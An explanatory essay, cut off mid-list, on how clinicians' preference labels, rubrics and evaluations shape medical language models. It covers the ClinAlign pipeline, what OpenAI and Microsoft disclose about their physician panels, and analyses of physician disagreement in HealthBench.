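# Whose preferences clinicians' feedback encodes in medical language models

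## How does a clinician's judgement get into a language model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on very large collections of writing, much of it from the internet, and then adjust it to make its answers more useful and less harmful. For a medical model, clinicians supply much of the material for that adjustment by comparing answers, writing scoring criteria and grading outputs. The clinicians who do this work for a given model make up its panel. A panel may have only a few dozen or a few hundred members, but their judgements help shape the answers given to everyone who uses the model. Developers publish little about who these members are.

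### One boy, three letters

Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, presented OpenAI's GPT-4 with the same invented patient three times. He was a 14-year-old boy whose height had always been around the 10th percentile for his age. His growth hormone peaked at 8 nanograms per millilitre in a stimulation test. A normal peak is usually above 10, but many countries outside the United States use a threshold of 7, so his result would be normal there. He had no known mutation that affects height, and his bone age was 15. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections, with rare adverse effects, for a gain of perhaps two centimetres or none.

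When GPT-4 was told to be a paediatric endocrinologist, it wrote to the insurer and strongly recommended starting growth hormone as soon as possible. As the insurer's representative, it wrote back that a peak of 8 does not usually indicate a deficiency and refused to pay. As the boy's parents, it told him that his levels were normal and that his height did not define him.

The case is now dated, and it is limited as evidence. The prompts for the endocrinologist and the parents fixed the conclusion in advance (seeking approval and discouraging the boy, respectively), and only the insurer's prompt left the outcome open. The letters therefore show how easily a user could steer GPT-4, but not which outcome it favoured without steering.

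The case separates judgements of fact from judgements of value. How many centimetres the injections would add and how often they do harm are matters of fact, so better studies can narrow the disagreement. But no study will settle whether two centimetres are worth two years of injections, because that depends on what people value. Yu and colleagues contrast the 14-year-old with a boy of eight who is below the 3rd percentile, has a hormone peak under 2 and carries a mutation in the growth hormone gene. Hardly anyone would object to treating him, because nearly every set of values would favour treatment in his case.

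Medical decision analysis, which goes back to the 1950s, deliberately separates the probability of an outcome from its utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is to the person concerned. One way to find a utility is the standard gamble. The analyst asks someone to choose between living in a poorer state of health for certain and a gamble that brings normal health with probability p and death otherwise, then varies p until the person has no preference between them. The method is slow and gives the utility for only one person.

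Clinicians' feedback to language models doesn't separate their medical knowledge from their values. A doctor who picks the answer advising against growth hormone for a boy may think that the drug won't work for him, or that it will work but isn't worth it. Her choice is recorded the same way in both cases, so training on it teaches the model a mixture of her knowledge and her values in unknown proportions.

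A user can add a role to the prompt, but most people will get the model's default behaviour. Isaac Kohane, who co-wrote the article, was still presenting the growth hormone case a year later. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports his argument that human feedback is a deeper ethical turning point than biased data, because feedback teaches a system whose perspective to put first.

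Newer models have measurable defaults. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. They asked each of 12 models, in the role of an experienced physician, to answer every dilemma ten times. Eleven of the models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each model put on four principles of medical ethics: patient autonomy, patient benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. A pooled comparison group of 25 US physicians gave autonomy 43.7% of the weight. Four models, including GPT 5.2, gave it between 6.1% and 12.8%. The other eight differed from the pooled physicians no more than individual physicians often did.

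These profiles are rough. When other physicians re-tagged which option served which principle, the top-ranked principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. The comparison physicians were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic centres. The study tested finished models, so it can't show which stage of training produced a given profile.

### Four ways in

A person writes a good example answer to a question, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT with about 40 contractors. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for written examples, 33,000 for comparisons between answers, and 31,000 for a final stage of automatic training with no human labels. The researchers wrote that the resulting model reflected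 the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and themselves, rather than any broader notion of human values. Developers of medical models have kept much of this method but use different people to write and compare answers.

A model trained to imitate good answers can learn those particular answers but little of the judgement behind them. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *ClinAlign*, before they built the pipeline described later. They took 3,000 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test set of 5,000 health conversations. Another model, given the physicians' scoring criteria and a clinician's ideal answer, wrote three answers to each question, and a small model then trained on all 9,000. The small model's score on those 3,000 questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 questions held back from training fluctuated without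 lasting improvement.

Clinicians' examples can also go into the prompt, without any training, but their effect is hard to predict. Kohane, working alone, decided which patient should come first in each of 200 pairs of simulated patients. Harvard Magazine reports that when he showed the models some of his decisions as guidance, GPT-4 moved closer to his choices and Anthropic's Claude moved away from them.

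**Pairwise comparisons.** Here the clinician writes nothing. She reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and that record is a preference label. Labels are much quicker to collect than written answers, but there are never enough of them to cover every answer a model might give. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula:

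P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a clinician prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher than B, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the clinicians' labels as closely as possible. The language model then writes new answers, which the reward model scores in place of the panel of clinicians. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

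The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the prediction. A reward model trained only on pairs can therefore rank answers as better or worse, but it has no threshold separating safe answers from unsafe ones. A clinician's forced choice between two dangerous answers is recorded in the same way as a choice between two excellent ones.

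*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model without a separate reward model. It rewrites the formula so that an answer's score depends on how much more likely the model being trained is to produce it than the starting version was. Training can then use the labels directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

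The change saves computing and removes a source of instability, but the model still depends on the panel as much as before, because the labels and the assumption about how preferences arise are the same.

**Rubrics.** A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, each with positive or negative points. HealthBench made the format prominent in medicine, with rubrics from 262 physicians whom OpenAI had recruited. The score of an answer is the points it earns divided by the maximum positive points. Suppose someone asks which painkiller to take for a swollen knee, and the rubric reads:

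- asks about kidney disease and blood thinners: +6
- names the signs that call for same-day care: +5
- explains in plain words: +4
- gives a dose of ibuprofen without asking anything: −5

The maximum is 15 points. An answer that names the warning signs, is plainly worded and also gives the dose earns 5 + 4 − 5 = 4 points, a score of 0.27. Without the sentence giving the dose, it would score 9/15, or 0.60. If another physician considered the dose a smaller fault and deducted only 2 points, the original answer would score 7/15, or 0.47. The two physicians may agree on every fact about ibuprofen and kidneys. The gap between 0.27 and 0.47 comes from how much each of them minds the risk.

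For training, a language model called the grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score becomes the reward. To see how much graders differ, Lyu and colleagues compared four sizes of the open model Qwen3 with GPT-4.1, the grader in the official HealthBench procedure, on 11,446 verdicts. The smallest agreed with GPT-4.1 on 76.4% of them, and the two largest on 87.6% and 87.9%. These figures measure agreement with another language model, not with a physician. Lyu and colleagues used the smaller of the two largest models for their own training, so GPT-4.1 would have decided roughly one verdict in eight differently.

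**Evaluations that decide which model is released.** When a company releases the candidate model that clinicians liked best, their judgement affects which model people use, even if the company never trains on their labels. The choice also misses whatever the clinicians weren't asked about. *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, reports 18,685 pairwise preferences on 13 clinical models from 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The same platform also recorded ratings from −2 to +2 on separate criteria, with negative scores marking unsafe, misleading or inadequate content. Models that clinicians often preferred still had substantial rates of negative scores for harmfulness and accuracy, and their weaknesses differed by medical specialty. One would expect this when clinicians are asked only which answer is better.

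The same material can be used to test a model and to train it. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) assembles 30 open medical test sets in a form that training software can also use, and identifies eight that come with separate training questions. At CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 case vignettes and contributed over 12,500 evaluations. The hospital used this material both to adjust and to assess a medical model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It reports clear gains on 11 measures, including safety and fairness. These gains show that the model moved towards what the participating clinicians wanted, but a different group of clinicians would have to assess it to establish whether they also consider it better.

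### ClinAlign from the first label to the trained model

Few developers describe every step from a clinician's judgement to a trained model in enough detail to follow. ClinAlign, from Ant Group and two Chinese universities, is an exception. Lyu and colleagues published it in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

The researchers began with 103,575 questions that ordinary users had put to chatbots, each with two competing answers and a record of which one someone had preferred. GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 medical questions. Physicians then labelled the answer pairs without relying on the earlier preferences, with three physicians working independently on each pair.

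All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, and the rest split two to one. Is that a lot? Three people tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time, so raw agreement flatters a panel. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the answer pairs and split two to one on the other 44.8%, where only one of the three pairings of physicians agreed. On average, two physicians from this panel therefore agreed on 0.552 + 0.448/3, or about 70% of the answer pairs. With two options, each chosen half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

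Lyu and colleagues report chance-corrected agreement of 0.47 overall, and 0.42 to 0.51 between individual annotators. The overall figure is slightly higher than their unanimity rate allows if annotators had only two options. A third option, such as "tie", could explain the difference by lowering the agreement expected by chance, but they don't mention one. Agreement is moderate whether we use the reported figure or calculate it from the unanimity rate. The 25 physicians whom Chandak and colleagues asked about ethical dilemmas reached only 0.244, though the cases were designed to divide opinion.

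The physicians matched the original users' labels at a rate of 0.60 to 0.64. This is raw agreement, so it is comparable to the physicians' 70% agreement with one another, not to their kappa of 0.47. On the kappa scale, with the same even odds of agreeing by chance, 0.60 to 0.64 becomes 0.20 to 0.28. Physicians therefore agreed with one another more than with users by 6 to 10 percentage points, a smaller gap than the term "clinician preference" might suggest.

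A majority vote turned each set of three labels into one. GPT-5.1 received the question, both answers and the winning label, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria that a good answer should meet. It was told to write only positive criteria, and the output format had no place for points, so the drafts left out the weighing on which the two physicians in the painkiller example differed.

A physician reviewed each draft rubric, flagged errors, made vague items more specific and added what was missing. A second physician then checked the result. If they disagreed, the rubric went through another round. Three quarters of the rubrics (5,297) passed in the first round, 1,083 needed two rounds and 654 needed three.

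The panel had 111 members, with surgery and internal medicine the largest specialties. The work took 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80, at $24 an hour. If those hours cover the labelling as well as the rubrics, each question got about five and a half minutes, spread over at least five physician readings. That is enough time to notice a wrong dose or a missing warning, but probably not to rethink a list of criteria that a fluent model has already written.

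The results roughly indicate how much the physicians' editing added. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on several versions of the criteria and tested it on HealthBench, its difficult subset HealthBench Hard, and the safety and ethics part of LLMEval-Med, another medical test. Scores are in per cent.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Safety and ethics |
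|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Principles, same 7,034 questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Principles, 16,872 questions added | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

With physician-revised rubrics, the headline score rises from 5.2% to 22.9%. The unrevised drafts account for 16 of those 17.7 points, so revision adds about two. It adds about four points on HealthBench as a whole, but on the safety and ethics test the revised rubrics lead to a lower score than the drafts. The published scores have no error margins, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

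GPT-5.1 wrote the drafts partly from the physicians' majority label, so the result doesn't show that the physicians hardly mattered. Because the experiment was not run with the users' labels in place of the physicians', it is unclear how much of the 16 points depends on clinicians having chosen the winning answers and how much on GPT-5.1's own standard for a good medical answer.

Some of the gain isn't specific to medicine. The same model, trained only on physician-revised medical rubrics, also improved on a creative writing test, from 13.2% to 55.3%. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to better general instruction following, which includes keeping track of what the user wants, organising advice and admitting limits. A model that learns to be thorough will satisfy more criteria on almost anyone's checklist. HealthBench's criteria came from a different set of physicians, so the improvement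 on HealthBench shows that training on one panel's rubrics can raise the score on another panel's, but thoroughness could account for much of that.

### From 111 physicians to questions none of them read

The last two rows of the table involve a further step, which extends the reach of a small panel's judgement the most. At $24 an hour, physicians are cheap by the standards of many countries, but Lyu and colleagues still found the work too expensive to scale. They noticed that the physicians kept making the same points in their edits, so they set out to extract those points.

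They worked with physicians to sort medical questions along four dimensions: urgency, how much uncertainty there is and whether asking more could reduce it, whether the user is a professional, and which of 21 tasks the user wants done. GPT-5.1 had proposed groupings for the tasks. The physicians added guidance on procedures and surgery, which the model had under-represented, because such questions came up often in practice. Surgeons were among the largest groups on the panel, so a panel of general practitioners might not have made the same addition.

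Software then grouped similar criteria within each category, and GPT-5.1 summarised each group in a single sentence, condensing roughly 60 items into one. This process was repeated up to three times, and physicians edited the results into 119 principles. If the finished rubrics had 7 to 20 items each, there were between 49,000 and 141,000 criteria to start with. Condensing on this scale keeps what many rubrics had in common, so a point that only one cardiologist insisted on will probably be lost, whether or not she was right.

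Much in the principles is a matter of value. One principle covers questions where danger can't be ruled out but key details are missing. It calls for calm, non-alarmist language, ordered next steps, and advice on when and where to seek care. Calm wording spares many people needless fright but may leave a few too relaxed about something serious. Weighing those effects is a value judgement, like deciding whether two centimetres are worth the injections.

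The researchers next took 16,872 medical questions from other public collections. One might come from a man with new tightness in his chest after exercise. GPT-5.1 would classify his question as possibly urgent, uncertain in a way that more details could reduce, asked by a layman, and about symptoms. The system uses this classification to retrieve the matching principles, an average of 22.9 per question. GPT-5.1 then rewrites them as 7 to 20 criteria for this case, which might include telling him to stop exercising and listing the signs that mean he should call an ambulance. The model in training writes eight answers, the grader scores them, and training pushes the model towards the higher-scoring ones.

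Nobody on the panel sees the man's question, the criteria or the answers. But if the physicians settled on calm wording for cases like his, the model learns calm wording from his question and from every other question in the same category. About seven in ten of the questions in the enlarged training pool are ones the panel never saw. Any mistake in sorting a question, rewriting a principle or grading an answer also enters training as though it were the physicians' judgement.

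The method works as measured by HealthBench. On the same 7,034 questions, criteria made from principles did about as well as rubrics that physicians had revised one by one. With the additional questions, the small model reached 27.2% on HealthBench Hard. A larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 15.0% to 33.4%, ahead of OpenAI's older o3 at 31.6%.

The principles can also work without any training. Lyu and colleagues packaged them as a tool that a model calls while answering. The tool classifies the question and produces criteria, and the model revises its draft to meet them. Scores on HealthBench Hard rose for several models over the first few rounds of revision and then levelled off. Anyone who adopts the tool applies the criteria of these 111 physicians to a model that none of them has examined.

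## Who gives the feedback now?

The 111 physicians behind ClinAlign shaped a research model. OpenAI's panel has a far larger audience, since the company says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 260 physicians across 60 countries, 49 languages and 26 medical specialties had reviewed over 700,000 example responses by June. That is almost 900,000 weekly users per physician, and an average of about 2,700 reviews each. OpenAI doesn't publish how the reviews are spread, so a few dozen physicians may have done most of them.

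### Panels that train and panels that test

A training panel's feedback changes how a model answers, while an evaluation panel assesses the answers. If the training panel also evaluates the model, its praise may show only that the model learned what the panel taught it.

OpenAI uses feedback from its physician network for both training and evaluation, but describes that use differently from post to post. In January 2026, when it launched its products for hospitals, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the physicians' feedback had "directly informed model training, safety mitigations, and product iteration". A day earlier, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), it had given examples of what the physicians shaped, such as how urgently ChatGPT should encourage people to see a clinician. In June, it described the feedback as a source of rubrics that help researchers measure answers. In September, it wrote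 in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) that the feedback "improves model behavior".

These statements are compatible, because a developer can use the same rubric as a test or as a reward. But OpenAI doesn't say which of the network's rubrics it uses for each purpose, or whether the physicians' choices train a reward model. We therefore know that the panel influences training, but not how or how much.

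Some of the physicians who help train the models also help test them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Becker's, a hospital trade publication, that many of the physicians behind ChatGPT Health had also worked on HealthBench (*The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*). A high HealthBench score for ChatGPT therefore partly reflects how well the model does what OpenAI's own advisers ask for.

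For another comparison, OpenAI had physicians write answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians. OpenAI doesn't say whether the panel was also separate from the network that had helped shape the model. If the panel and the network overlapped, the result is weaker evidence that physicians in general would prefer the model's answers.

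*HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), a newer OpenAI test, uses conversations that physicians wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for health professionals. At least three physicians worked on the rubric for each conversation. According to a review for clinicians, OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), the test had 190 contributors across 50 countries and 525 finished tasks.

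Microsoft leaves its panel's role unclear. Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Copilot Health*, credit an internal clinical team and more than 230 outside physicians from over 24 countries, who supply medical knowledge, comments on safety and practical experience. By the time the product opened to subscribers, Microsoft's *Copilot Health* gave the number as over 250. This description could fit physicians who grade thousands of answers or physicians who join a call every few months. Microsoft promises not to train AI on users' Copilot Health conversations, but that promise doesn't cover the physicians' feedback.

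Anthropic's description of its training data is broader still. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's documentation for Claude 4, which lists data from labelling services and paid contractors among the sources. Clinicians may be among those contractors, but the passage doesn't give their professions. Anthropic has shown results on MedCalc, which tests medical calculations, and MedAgentBench, which tests whether a model completes medical tasks, as evidence of medical performance. A panel's preferences have less room to affect scores on tests like these than on a rubric about tone or urgency.

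iFlytek's health company, in China, kept the two jobs apart. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro draft training rubrics for about 50,000 questions. Medical professionals corrected the drafts in batches of 500, and the corrected rubrics went back into the prompt as examples for the next round. Reading every rubric would have taken about 100 batches, so the professionals probably saw only a part of what the model learned from. For the test set, licensed physicians checked the answers to all 795 questions against the rubrics. Their weighted kappa was 0.88, though checking an answer against written criteria leaves less to disagree about than choosing a favourite.

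Two other Chinese projects built tests. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), physicians curated 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which draws on consultations at the online platform JD Health, physicians sent each model-written rubric back for revision until they had no more corrections.

Some evaluation panels are much smaller. For *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) asked medical trainees to answer exam questions and mark which sentences in the patient's history mattered, then compared their choices with those of language models. For *WHBench*, Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) had clinicians write reference answers to 47 questions on women's health. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the 22 models being tested, then scored the models' responses using these answers as a guide.

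### The published details

The table shows what developers have published about five of these panels. "Not reported" means the detail is missing from the developer's description of the panel, though the appendices of the research papers may include it. The table doesn't cover Google or the start-up Hippocratic AI, so other companies may have reported details that are missing here.

| Panel | Use | Size | Profession | Country | Specialty | Seniority | Sex | Pay | Recruited by |
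|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation | Over 260 | Physicians | 60 countries; shares not reported | 26 specialties; shares not reported | Licensed; years not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Over 250 | Physicians | More than 24 countries; shares not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
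| ProMedical, Geng and colleagues | Training and evaluation, described separately | Five to sort the questions; a "cohort" to grade the test | "Medical professionals" for training, licensed physicians for the test | Not reported | Not reported | Average of eight years for the five | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| MedPAIR, Hao and colleagues | Evaluation | 36 | Medical students and more senior trainees | Not reported; most had passed a US exam | Not reported | Mean age 26.4 | Demographics in appendix | Not reported | Centaur Labs, a labelling company |
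| WHBench, Maurya and colleagues | Evaluation | 4–6 for each question | Physicians, surgeons and nurses | Not reported | Mostly women's health, some orthopaedics | 8–20 years | Not reported | Not reported | Dandi Fertility for the nurses; others not reported |

The two company panels, OpenAI's and Microsoft's, are the largest, and the least is known about their members. Both companies report the number of people and countries, but not how members are distributed by country or any other characteristic. The only pay rate available for comparison is ClinAlign's $24 an hour.

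The research papers have more detail, but it needs careful reading. Hao and colleagues report that 81.8% of their labellers had passed the first part of the US medical licensing exam and that 77.3% were at an advanced stage of training. Neither percentage is possible for all 36 labellers, but they match 18 and 17 people out of 22, so they probably describe 22 trainees who answered a survey. The other 14 may have been quite different.

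In WHBench, the obstetricians, gynaecological surgeons and orthopaedic surgeons hold an MBBS. Medical schools in India, Britain and many other countries award this degree, while American schools award the MD or DO. The degrees suggest that several of these doctors trained outside the United States, but don't show where they practise now. This matters because answers in the test should follow up-to-date guidelines, including those of American professional societies.

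### What "60 countries" can mean

OpenAI has put the number of countries at 60 since HealthBench came out in May 2025, but the wording has varied. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported the company's claim that its 262 physicians "have practiced in 60 countries". HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) described them as "practicing across 60 countries". OpenAI's own 2026 posts have used "have practiced in 60 countries", "60 countries of practice" and "across 60 countries".

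Doctors who have practised in a country may no longer work there. A doctor who qualified in Lagos, spent two years in Dublin and now works in Houston has practised in three countries. Thirty such doctors, if no two had previously worked in the same country, could account for all 60 countries while all working in Houston. The wording would allow for such a panel, though nothing suggests that OpenAI's looks like this.

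A count also treats a country with one physician like a country with a hundred. The effective number of countries corrects for that:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Each p is one country's share of the panel. If 60 countries have equal shares, the effective number is 60. If 60% of the panel instead practises in one country and the rest is spread evenly over 59 others, the first country contributes 0.6² = 0.36 to the sum, and the other 59 together contribute 0.4²/59, or about 0.003. The effective number is then 1/0.363, or about 2.8. On a panel of 260, that would mean 156 physicians in one country and an average of fewer than two in each of the others. Spreading the other 40% over more countries would barely raise the effective number, because the 0.36 keeps it below 2.8.

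The 60% is invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the shares. Even the real shares might mislead, because a model learns from judgements, and some physicians may contribute far more of them than others. If ten of 260 physicians did half the reviewing and the other 250 split the rest evenly, the same formula gives an effective number of about 38 reviewers. If those ten all worked in one country, at least half the reviewing would come from that country, even if the list of members looked well balanced.

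The formula can also show that a panel is fairly broad. According to OpenMFM, ten of the 28 specialties in HealthBench Professional supply 57.7% of the examples. If the shares are equal within the top ten and within the other 18, the effective number of specialties is 23. This is the maximum for that split, but it is much closer to the actual number of specialties than in the invented case.

Whether a panel is representative depends on the population in question, so adding countries doesn't automatically help. Copilot Health launched only for adults in the United States. Microsoft's physicians from more than 24 countries may catch problems that Americans would miss, but a panel drawn from rural Montana, the Bronx and a Texas border town might represent those adults better, even though its effective number of countries would be one.

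### Who is missing

In the table, only WHBench mentions nurses, and they came through a company specialising in fertility care. ProMedical's "medical professionals" and Microsoft's internal clinical team might also include nurses.

No row names pharmacists, although Optometry Times (2026) reports that verified pharmacists in the United States can use ChatGPT for Clinicians, as can physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes the people who have reviewed OpenAI's model responses as "physician advisors", and physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench Professional. As far as OpenAI has said, physicians have graded the model that answers pharmacists' questions.

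The table includes no community health workers or patients. Microsoft comes closest to including patients, having asked organisations that represent patients, caregivers and older adults to help shape Copilot Health, but it doesn't say whether any of their members rated answers.

It is harder to tell whether clinicians outside large hospitals are missing, because OpenAI and Microsoft don't publish where their physicians work. Becker's identified 13 HealthBench contributors at American health systems, including Stanford, Mass General Brigham and Mount Sinai. But it was looking for people with that kind of affiliation, so its list would leave out village doctors however many OpenAI had hired. The 13 names show that big American institutions are represented among the 262 contributors, but not that they dominate.

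### How people end up on a panel

None of these panels is a random sample from a register of clinicians, and each recruitment method reaches some people more easily than others. A labelling company reaches people who have signed up for piecework, and half of the MedPAIR trainees reported familiarity with using language models in clinical work. A hospital that asks its own staff, as CHUV did in Lausanne, gets clinicians from many specialties but the habits of only one institution. Calls for volunteers favour people with time to spare and an interest in the subject.

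Pay also affects who gives feedback, and its effect varies by place. At $24 an hour, a doctor whose hospital pays her $15 gains by taking the work. One who can earn $120 in a clinic would lose money, so she has little reason to accept unless she is interested in the work or still in training. A developer could attract both by offering $150, but at that rate ClinAlign's budget of $15,172.80 would have bought 101 hours instead of 632. Cheap labels therefore tend to come from countries where doctors earn less, or from junior people in countries where they earn more.

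Language further limits who can give feedback. OpenAI's network covers 49 languages and HealthBench's conversations are multilingual, but *ClinConsensus* describes HealthBench as English-authored and without coverage of China-specific guidelines. Physicians who speak Portuguese don't necessarily write criteria in it. If the instructions and rubrics are in English, Brazilian doctors have to be comfortable working in English to take part, and those who are comfortable are more likely to have trained abroad or to work in a private or university hospital. OpenAI could show how much this matters by publishing how many judgements its physicians made in each language.

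The need to sign a contract also limits who gives feedback, because some hospitals restrict outside work and a physician who thinks that chatbots shouldn't give medical advice at all is unlikely to sign up to improve one. The developer also decides what the physicians who do sign may judge. Geng and colleagues built their scoring so that the answer with fewer safety violations always wins, however helpful the other one is. On JD Health, physicians must keep their replies short, and *MedRealMM* turned that rule into a scoring criterion. HealthBench Professional deducts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters, to stop models from gaining by padding. All three rules may be sensible, but users could easily mistake them for clinical judgement.

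Selection can continue after recruitment. MedPAIR's trainees chose the right answer in only 2,918 of 6,224 attempts, and Hao and colleagues discarded the sentence markings that accompanied wrong answers. That is reasonable for exam questions with a known answer. But there is no answer key for how strongly to urge someone to see a doctor, so a developer who drops raters whose judgments differ from the rest may be excluding a legitimate point of view.

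A bigger panel doesn't correct for differences in who joins. Suppose a country's doctors are evenly split on whether to send a patient with a certain symptom to a clinic the same day or let her wait at home. If 1% of the doctors who would send her join the panel, and 3% of those who would let her wait, three quarters of the panel will favour waiting. Recruiting ten times as many doctors in the same proportions would leave the split at three to one and only make the developer more confident in it.

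## How much do clinicians disagree, and what does training do with the disagreement?

Selective recruitment biases a model only if the clinicians who don't take part would have judged its answers differently. The largest public record of how physicians differ comes from HealthBench. To check the benchmark's automatic grader, OpenAI had physicians grade model answers and released their verdicts with a code in place of each name. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

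Each case consists of a conversation, a model's answer and a single criterion, and physicians judge whether the answer meets the criterion. The verdicts come from 186 physicians and cover 29,511 cases. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

The physicians marked criteria as "met" 77% of the time. Two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35% of cases. Two physicians grading the same case disagreed about 22% of the time, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 1 − 0.22/0.35, or a little under 0.4. ClinAlign's physicians agreed about as well when they chose between whole answers, although a written criterion ought to leave less room for personal preference.

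### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the verdicts (how much the verdicts differ from one another) among three sources. Their statistical model gives each physician a constant leniency and each of the 34 criteria a constant difficulty. The third source is the remainder, which is the variance that leniency and difficulty don't explain.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
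|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Attempts to explain the disagreement mostly failed. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others, but differences between criteria explain only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A program given the full text of the conversation, answer and criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance.

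Specialty was not much better at explaining the disagreement. A language model sorted the questions into 26 specialties, and an overall test found slightly more variation between them than chance would produce. But no pair differed reliably when Borgohain and Mariathas compared all 300 pairs of specialties and corrected for the number of comparisons. It also didn't seem to matter whether physicians were grading questions from their own field.

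Missing context had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately tagged 8,526 cases by the kind of uncertainty the question involved. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 28.0% of those where the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously, an odds ratio of 2.55. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

A developer could therefore get clinicians to agree more often by adding detail to the test questions. But people who ask a chatbot about chest pain will still leave out their age and medication, so more detailed test questions would hide this disagreement without settling how a model should answer those people.

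Graders split on 13.4% of cases where the medicine was unsettled, practically the same rate as in cases with no uncertainty. They were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not how they would treat the patient, so the similar rates don't show that physicians agree about hard medical questions. If the criterion is that the answer says the evidence is mixed, two physicians who would treat the patient in opposite ways can both tick "met".

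### Does it hardly matter which physicians are asked?

A developer could read the table as good news. If the individual physician explains only 2.4% of the variance, one licensed physician seems about as good as another, and the missing details about panels described in the previous section would matter little.

The argument holds up well for leniency. A variance of 0.0043 means a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, so a fairly strict physician passes about 69% of answers and a fairly lenient one about 82%. These differences nearly average out across 100 physicians recruited without regard to leniency, and the panel's average would typically be off by less than one percentage point.

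But the 2.4% measures only differences in overall leniency. For example, two groups of physicians might grade 100 answers, 50 about antibiotics and 50 about back pain. Everyone in the first group marks the antibiotics answers "met" and the back pain answers "not met", and everyone in the second group does the opposite. Every physician has passed half of the answers, so the physician's share of the variance is zero, yet replacing the first group with the second would reverse all 100 labels.

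The data show some sign of this pattern. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for each physician treating each criterion differently, the share of variance attributed to the criterion halved. This suggests that about 8% of the variance, more than three times the share for leniency, comes from particular physicians applying particular criteria differently.

The remaining 81.8% of the variance combines disagreement between physicians with differences in whether answers meet a criterion, because the statistical model has no term for the case itself. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two graders disagree. Here it is about 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the part due to graders' leniency leaves about 58 percentage points of disagreement in the remainder. The other 23 or so points come from differences between answers on which physicians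 agreed.

Those 58 points may reflect stable differences of outlook, in which case the choice of panel could matter a great deal. They may instead reflect slips and moods, in which case another panel would make different errors but produce much the same average. Nobody graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate the two. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and matched their own previous diagnosis only 53% of the time. Inconsistency on that scale would account for much of the 58 points.

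The dataset has other gaps that bear on this question:

- The codes that replaced the physicians' names carry no country, so nobody outside OpenAI can test whether physicians from one health system grade differently from those in another.
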